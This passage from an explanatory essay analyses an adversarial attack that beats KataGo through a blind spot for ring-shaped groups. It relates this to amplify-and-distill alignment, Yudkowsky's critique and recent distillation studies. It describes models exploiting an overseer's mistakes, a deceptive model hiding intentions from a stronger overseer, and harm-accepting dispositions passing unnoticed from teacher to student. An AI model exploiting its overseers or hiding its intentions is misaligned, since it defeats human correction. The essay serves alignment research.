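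This works on a line of stones, or on a group that branches like a tree, because every message eventually reaches an end. In a ring, a message can keep going round and count the same liberties again. If the ring has 20 stones and six liberties, a message has gone all the way round after 20 steps and counted all six. After 40 steps it has counted 12, so a group in serious danger looks very safe. A correct rule would have to track which stones had already been counted, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and they appear constantly in training.

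The best evidence for this comes from editing positions. When Wu broke a ring so that it no longer connected back to itself, KataGo no longer misjudged the position, even if the inner group was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. He also tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another open-source replication of AlphaZero), and all three badly misjudged them.

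Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea but noted that he had no direct proof. The post expresses more doubt, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success on them supports his explanation.

KataGo's input also marks groups that have only one, two or three liberties left, so the network receives a correct count only when the ring is nearly out of liberties. This could be why its estimate often collapses so late.

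Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, only one of which contained a ring. The change did not affect any group's safety or the best move, and it altered the score by at most one point. At layer 26 of the 40-block network, two or three of the 256 channels differed between the two positions across the entire board. (A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board, that a layer passes to the next.) Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

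The same channels stood out when the original network was compared with a later one that had trained on ring positions. The pattern disappeared in a control pair of positions, where the ring was already broken and the change was irrelevant. These channels therefore seem to respond to the ring itself and not to small changes in general.

This does not show that the network counts liberties twice, or that the error begins at layer 26. The original and retrained networks were already noticeably different by about layer 21, so the channels may reflect an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels. If changing their values corrected KataGo's judgment of rings, that would be much stronger evidence that the channels contribute to the error.

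The transformer's defeat counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, since a transformer does not have to pass information from point to point across the board. But this transformer may have had too few layers to analyse a ring properly.

Tseng and colleagues tested that objection on smaller boards, where connecting distant points should be easier. The adversary trained against the transformer still beat it on 13-by-13 boards when the transformer used 512 visits. The original adversary needed boards of at least 12 by 12 to beat KataGo, so the transformer had little or no advantage. The transformer misjudged the hand-built ring even on an 11-by-11 board. These tests make lack of depth a less likely cause.

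A convolutional network trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower level of playing strength than the transformer, which is weak evidence in the transformer's favour. But the transformer was vulnerable too, so convolution is clearly not necessary for the weakness. Wu's broader idea could still be right, because any kind of network might learn a simple counting rule if that rule works in nearly every training game.

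### What the theory of self-play promises

A program can play millions of games against itself and still have such an obvious weakness, even though some idealized forms of self-play provably remove every weakness. In one of them, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit a player who follows it.

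In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains only against its latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settles. If it trains against its full history of strategies instead, its average strategy approaches playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

KataGo's training differs from this ideal because KataGo plays against its current self, not a mixture of all its past play, and only approximates the best reply. The approximation probably matters more for rings. An exact best reply to KataGo would have exploited the weakness at once, but KataGo's search did not explore the moves that would have done so. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may discourage exploration, leaving the program stuck where no small change in its play would help.

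They propose two alternatives to ordinary self-play as future work, without testing either on Go. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017 that keeps a population of policies. It calculates how often to use each one to make the mixture hardest to beat, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock would add paper. Paper beats rock, so the best mixture is now all paper, and the next addition is scissors. With all three, the best mixture is one third of each, and no new policy can beat it.

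In Go, PSRO would deliberately train opponents to find weaknesses, much as Wang and colleagues did, but the computation required makes this difficult. The nine rounds of attack and defense were a simpler version of the same idea, and most of their computation went to finding attacks. PSRO would need a way to train each new opponent with less computation, or to learn more from each one.

The other proposal is DeepNash, a DeepMind program from 2022 that plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot identify their opponent's pieces. DeepNash learns without search. Its training penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference. This stops the policy from cycling between strategies, and the method approximates a Nash equilibrium in a game whose tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's.

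That scale is impressive, but Stratego is a different kind of problem because its hidden information forces players to be unpredictable, whereas a perfect Go player could make the same move every time in a given position. If KataGo fails mainly because its network generalises badly from the rings in its training games, preventing cycles would not be enough, because DeepNash would still have to encounter enough kinds of ring and learn what they have in common.

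### Which explanation fits best

The evidence suggests that self-play and search both contributed. Self-play produced few dangerous rings, so the network could settle on a way of evaluating groups that fails on them but works almost everywhere else. The search then relied on those evaluations and repeated the error. The evidence is strongest for the search's role and weakest for the exact rule the network learned, though double counting remains a plausible guess.

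It is also unclear how much of the blind spot comes from the training data and how much from the network. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* pointed out that the two explanations are compatible. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, and the adversary would then move to another, which is somewhat like what happened over the nine rounds.

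An experiment without self-play could help show whether the blind spot comes from self-play or from the networks themselves. Researchers could train convolutional networks and transformers on many varied ring positions, with outcomes calculated by exact local search, and then test them on shapes left out of training. If the networks handled the new shapes, and fresh adversaries could no longer beat them with rings, the problem would lie mainly in the positions that self-play had produced. If they failed despite plentiful, correct examples, the networks would be the more likely cause. In Riis's experiment of this kind with 20-heap Nim, a million correct examples were not enough for a network given only the current position.

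A smaller experiment could show which of the network's outputs causes the search to fail. Researchers could keep the original KataGo's priors but take the values from a network that evaluates the test positions correctly. If the search then saved the ring, the wrong values would have been the main obstacle. If it still failed, the priors would be keeping the search from examining the necessary moves.

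## How far the comparison with amplify-and-distill holds

Christiano bases the comparison on how repeating the loop many times moves AlphaGo Zero's training toward a fixed point of tree search. He hoped to run the same loop with an improvement operator that also preserves alignment.

The argument works by induction. If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, then every later model is aligned as long as the first one is. But both steps have to succeed in every round. If each round had a 1% chance of losing alignment, the chance of losing it at some point in 50 rounds would be about 40%. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano hopes that thinking for longer might make a policy more aligned as well as smarter, if it starts out close enough to aligned, so that small flaws shrink instead of accumulating.

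Christiano did not expect tree search to preserve alignment outside games. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explained that MCTS maximises whatever function it receives, so if that function leaves out something people care about, a stronger search can do more damage. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where winning is the whole goal.

A fixed point can also be a bad policy. KataGo's network and search both rated certain rings as safe, so copying the search could not correct the network. The quality of the final policy depends on where the particular operator leads. When a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model, the limit is an enormous tree of humans who consult one another, according to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it exactly would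 take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. HCH's alignment would depend on the people in the tree and how they behaved, and its abilities would depend on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no team can reach by dividing up the work, HCH would not solve them.

### What a winner provides

A game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play at random. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that this keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. A question such as which of two transit systems a city should build has no comparable result, at least for many years. Someone else suggested that amplify-and-distill is also tied to reality, because at the lowest level of the process a human answers without consulting a model. The reply was that this helps when collecting training data, but a search also gets results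 from the games it simulates, and a question-answering model has nothing similar.

Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in a real sense, and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general.

Christiano's post wrongly includes "a rollout to see who wins" in AlphaGo Zero's amplification step. The original AlphaGo used rollouts (playouts) in its search, but AlphaGo Zero does not. Most of this grounding comes instead from training the value output on the results of self-play games, so AlphaGo Zero's training step is only partly distillation. The mistake doesn't affect the fixed-point argument, but the game results give AlphaGo Zero a source of outside information that pure amplify-and-distill lacks.

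Even that information did not remove the blind spot, and self-play results can hide an error that both players share. Open-ended questions provide even less information for correcting such an error. But a person overseeing a language model can at least question a suspicious answer, whereas nobody reviews millions of self-play positions.

### High averages and single failures

A rare weakness barely affects a Go program's rating, but a powerful AI system that behaves well on average might do irreversible harm in a rare case where it behaves badly. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the worry that a model could perform well on its training inputs but behave unacceptably on some other input. Following Christiano, it requires the model to always behave acceptably, but to earn high reward only on average.

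*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, uses AlphaZero-style programs as evidence that worst-case reliability may continue to lag behind average ability. The cyclic attack on KataGo supports this claim.

But Christiano distinguishes benign failures, where a system is incompetent, from malign ones, where it applies its intelligence to something people do not want. Malign failures worry him most, and KataGo's is benign, since it still plays to win when it loses a ring. He is also more hopeful about preventing malign failures. He argues that a system needs abilities developed in training to pursue a bad end intelligently, so the relevant parts of the network must have been active on training inputs, where developers can look for them. If he is right, mistakes on unfamiliar Go positions are a poor guide to how hard malign failures would be to find.

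Benign failures can still cause trouble when one model supervises another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that alignment methods that train a system on an overseer's feedback are especially sensitive to an unreliable overseer, because the training rewards exploiting the overseer's mistakes. The cyclic adversary is an example of how this can happen. It was rewarded only for winning and ended up specialising in the positions that KataGo misjudged.

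### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a longer critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal.

He accepts that AlphaGo's search amplifies its network, but he thinks the reasons are specific to games. People understand MCTS and know why running it for longer usually helps. The system also stays directed at winning because the search ends with a formal test of who won.

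Yudkowsky contrasts this with a recurrent network that can process the same Go position repeatedly and plays somewhat better with more repetitions. A developer could train a second network to go directly to the state the first reaches after 100 repetitions, then continue from there. But if the original network stops improving at some point, so will the loop, and no outside signal would reveal that it had stopped. Christiano agrees that amplification cannot do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He does not consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

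Another objection is that a system made of aligned parts can be misaligned. If well-meaning people carried out a computer program by hand without knowing what it did, their good intentions would not affect the result. Yudkowsky fears that amplification would resemble this if each person worked on a small piece of the problem for a day and nobody understood the whole.

Christiano replied that he does not assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he wants to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together. He thought the main disagreement was about whether intellectual work can be divided into pieces, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it. Go provides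 little evidence about whether a combination of aligned agents stays aligned, because the positions in a search tree have no intentions that the search as a whole could lose.

The Go evidence is more useful on Yudkowsky's question about imperfect copies. He agrees that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but asks how quickly this assurance weakens when the imitation is inexact. The answer depends on the kind of error. A model that acted just like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be fine, but one that merely passed for human in conversation could differ from a human in any way that people fail to notice. Imitating someone exactly may also be harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Go master Shusaku, whom it is easier to beat with a program than to imitate so well that a scholar could not tell the program's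 games from his.

Without search, KataGo's network mostly plays like a weaker version of the full program. But it also passes in positions where passing loses immediately, a mistake that a short search usually prevents. A distilled network can therefore be slightly worse than the full program in familiar situations and behave very differently from it in strange ones.

Christiano does not expect perfect imitation either. He wants a smarter overseer that can see how a weaker model chose its actions, along with methods for finding the situations where the model would fail. He called Yudkowsky's points "legitimate difficulties", but thought most of them would also affect other approaches to alignment.

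### Whether distillation can be safe and competitive

One commenter on Christiano's post considered distillation the hardest part of the proposal, because ordinary supervised learning doesn't guarantee that the new model is safe. Christiano had suggested adversarial training, verification and transparency to make the model safer. The commenter doubted that a developer who used these methods could keep up with competitors who trained models without restrictions.

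The commenter guessed how long a safe version of amplify-and-distill would take, compared with the time OpenAI would need to build an AI with general human-level abilities if it ignored safety. The commenter gave a 5% chance that the safe version would take no more than twice as long, a 30% chance that it would take no more than ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take no more than a hundred times as long. If that is right, the approach would need help from governments to hold back less careful developers. Christiano had been more optimistic. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents at the state of the art at "perhaps as high as 50%", although that estimate concerned one particular kind of agent.

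Neither estimate came from an experiment. Hubinger asks separately whether a leading developer could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would be good enough for the work people want from AI. Such estimates combine the two questions. The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go provide a small measurement of each. Most of the computation went to finding attacks, and the final victim was somewhat weaker at normal Go and still only partly protected.

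### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them. Christiano recognised that failing to find such an input does not show that none exists. He gave an example where finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, so an hour of searching would reach the 11th failure and a day only the 16th. Widespread use will expose the system to far more situations than its developers could test.

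This is close to what happened in Go, where new adversaries kept beating the defended programs. Go should have been easier than the real problem in one respect, because the final score shows whether an attack worked, whereas in language tasks someone has to recognise the failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes one such language task, training a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets injured, and a tool built to help people search for examples that fooled it.

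Christiano suggested making the adversary's job easier. The Go experiments did not fully test this, because the adversaries could not read the victim's weights. In Hubinger's version, the amplified system, which is usually stronger than the model, estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically. Training then lowers this estimate while teaching the model to imitate the amplified system. The amplified system could also inspect the model with other tools whenever the model's training target changes. Hubinger warns that a deceptive model might still hide its intentions from a stronger overseer.

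Go suggests a simpler problem, which is that the overseer may share the model's mistake, as even KataGo's longest searches did in ring positions.

The goal of verification is to prove that no input can make the model behave badly. This is difficult for large networks and requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has for most tasks. Christiano proposed using a slow, trusted model as the definition. The proof would then show that the fast model agrees with the slow one on every input, which is the strictest form of faithful distillation. In Go, such a proof would rule out most losses to the pass attack but not to the cyclic attack, because the cyclic attack also beats the search.

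Transparency means examining a model's internal computation to predict when it will fail. Wang and colleagues did a little of this when they found channels in KataGo's network that responded to rings, but they knew what to look for because an adversary had already exposed the weakness. Christiano also cautioned against repeatedly training away every failure such tools reveal, because this might leave only failures that people cannot understand.

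### Running the loop without a reward

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* partly because of the concern that amplification lacks the grounding Go has. They trained a transformer on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, without showing it the correct answers to the full problems.

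In one task, each of 64 items points to another item, and the goal is to find which item you reach by following *k* pointers from a given start. Looking up a single pointer is easy, and a longer chain can be split in half. To follow ten pointers, the system uses the model to find where the first five lead, then uses it again to find where the next five lead from there. For eleven, it then follows one more pointer.

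A hand-written program took the human's place and split up the questions. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at once:

1. The program answered some questions with the model's help, and the system recorded each decision it made.
2. A second network learned to predict those decisions, so that the system would not have to consult the program every time.
3. The second network and the model worked together to answer many more questions.
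4. The model learned to give the resulting answers in one step.

The model's answers were random at first. It learned to answer the questions it needed no help with, then those whose answers it could build from earlier answers, and so on.

The loop learned all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training than a model that learned directly from correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task. This difference would matter a great deal if a person had to split the questions.

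In the pointer task, copying errors also carried over from shorter journeys to longer ones. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. On longer journeys, that system was slightly less accurate than the model had been on shorter ones, because several intermediate answers all had to be right. If two answers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 98% of the time. The loop stayed stable because the model kept improving on the short journeys as it learned the longer ones.

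The result weakens the objection that such a loop needs a winner or a reward. However, the system still received accurate information from outside the model. It got the correct answer whenever it looked up a single pointer, and the hand-written program always split questions validly. Correct answers were therefore a fixed point by design. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up realistic problems. They also note that the training questions must cover every subquestion that may arise, much as an apprentice in Go needs to train on the positions it will reach.

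The experiments also did not test whether distillation preserves values. The model learned to give the team's answers, but it could have produced them in a different way. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many applications would involve learning a reward from the amplified team and then training the model to maximise it. That would bring back the incentive to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

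### Distilling a debate between language models

More recent experiments have distilled language models' slow reasoning into faster or smaller models. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, used a debate as the slow process. Five copies of a model answered the same question, read one another's reasoning, and revised their answers over several rounds. Luo and colleagues then trained a single model on reasoning that led to a correct answer, especially when a debater had made a mistake and then fixed it.

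Across several models and datasets, distillation raised accuracy by an average of 4.8%, bringing the single model close to the full debate. The gains were usually 4–6% on the kind of problem used in training and 1–3% on other kinds. An AI grader also scored how well a small model checked its own intermediate steps, and the average score rose from 2.41 to 4.07 with the most effective method. This suggests that the model learned some of the debate's ways of reasoning as well as its answers.

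The student's capacity limited what it could learn. Increasing the number of debaters from 5 to 10 or 20 slightly helped a student with 8 billion parameters, but did not help one with 0.6 billion and sometimes made it worse.

The debaters in the main experiments were copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the students were learning from a larger model as well as from a debate. The gains therefore do not show how much a model would improve by learning from debates among copies of itself. Luo and colleagues also checked the answers against known solutions, which played the same role as the result of a game in Go.

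### Correct answers that teach bad habits

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, used the same model as teacher and student, except that the teacher could see the solution to each maths problem. Without the solutions, the model scored 30% on 100 difficult problems and wrote about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. With them, it scored 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer. Its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per answer to 9.

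Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each type and tested it on new problems:

| Training data | AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | MATH500 (broader set) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The student had learned to reason as confidently as a teacher that had the solution. Without the solution, the student needed to check its reasoning and try alternatives. Chess networks without search face a similar problem when they copy an attack that only a search could carry out.

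To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning but penalised words that express uncertainty. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, although accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that losing those words contributed to the decline seen with self-distillation.

Repeating the process made things worse. When the teacher was updated to match the student, even slowly, it became more confident, and the student then copied that extra confidence. A fixed teacher caused less damage. In other studies, self-distillation helped when the training and test problems were alike, as in a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. So a loop can look successful on familiar tasks while removing a habit the model needs for unfamiliar ones.

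### Whether a teacher's values carry over

Game programs cannot show whether a student inherits its teacher's values, because the rules of Go fix the goal. Tang and Yen (2026) came closer to testing this in *Imprinting*. They used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of the language model Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people and another to be less willing. Both copies and the unmodified original then answered science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to the same set of questions and used them to train smaller models from other developers or earlier generations.

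They measured the result with scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between pursuing its assigned objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Unmodified version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Student (Qwen2.5-7B), by teacher | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
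| Student (Granite-4.1-8B), by teacher | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students moved toward their teachers' dispositions even though the training questions had nothing to do with safety. These results are averages, so a student and its teacher may still choose differently in particular scenarios. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and the students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent relation to their teachers'.

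Related work calls this kind of transfer subliminal learning. In the standard example, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. That paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, so it may depend on how the student is trained. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that a preference for an animal could pass through paraphrased text even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

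In amplify-and-distill, an aligned teacher may pass on some of its disposition to the student along with its skills. But if the teacher has a hidden flaw, checking that its answers are correct and harmless will not reliably prevent the student from acquiring the flaw.

Tang and Yen tried several ways to remove the effect. They excluded from training the roughly 2% of tokens where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have written something different. This cut the difference between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the difference. Further training on human preferences about safety made the students avoid harm more often, but the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still did so only 39% of the time, compared with 52% for the student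 of the unmodified teacher.
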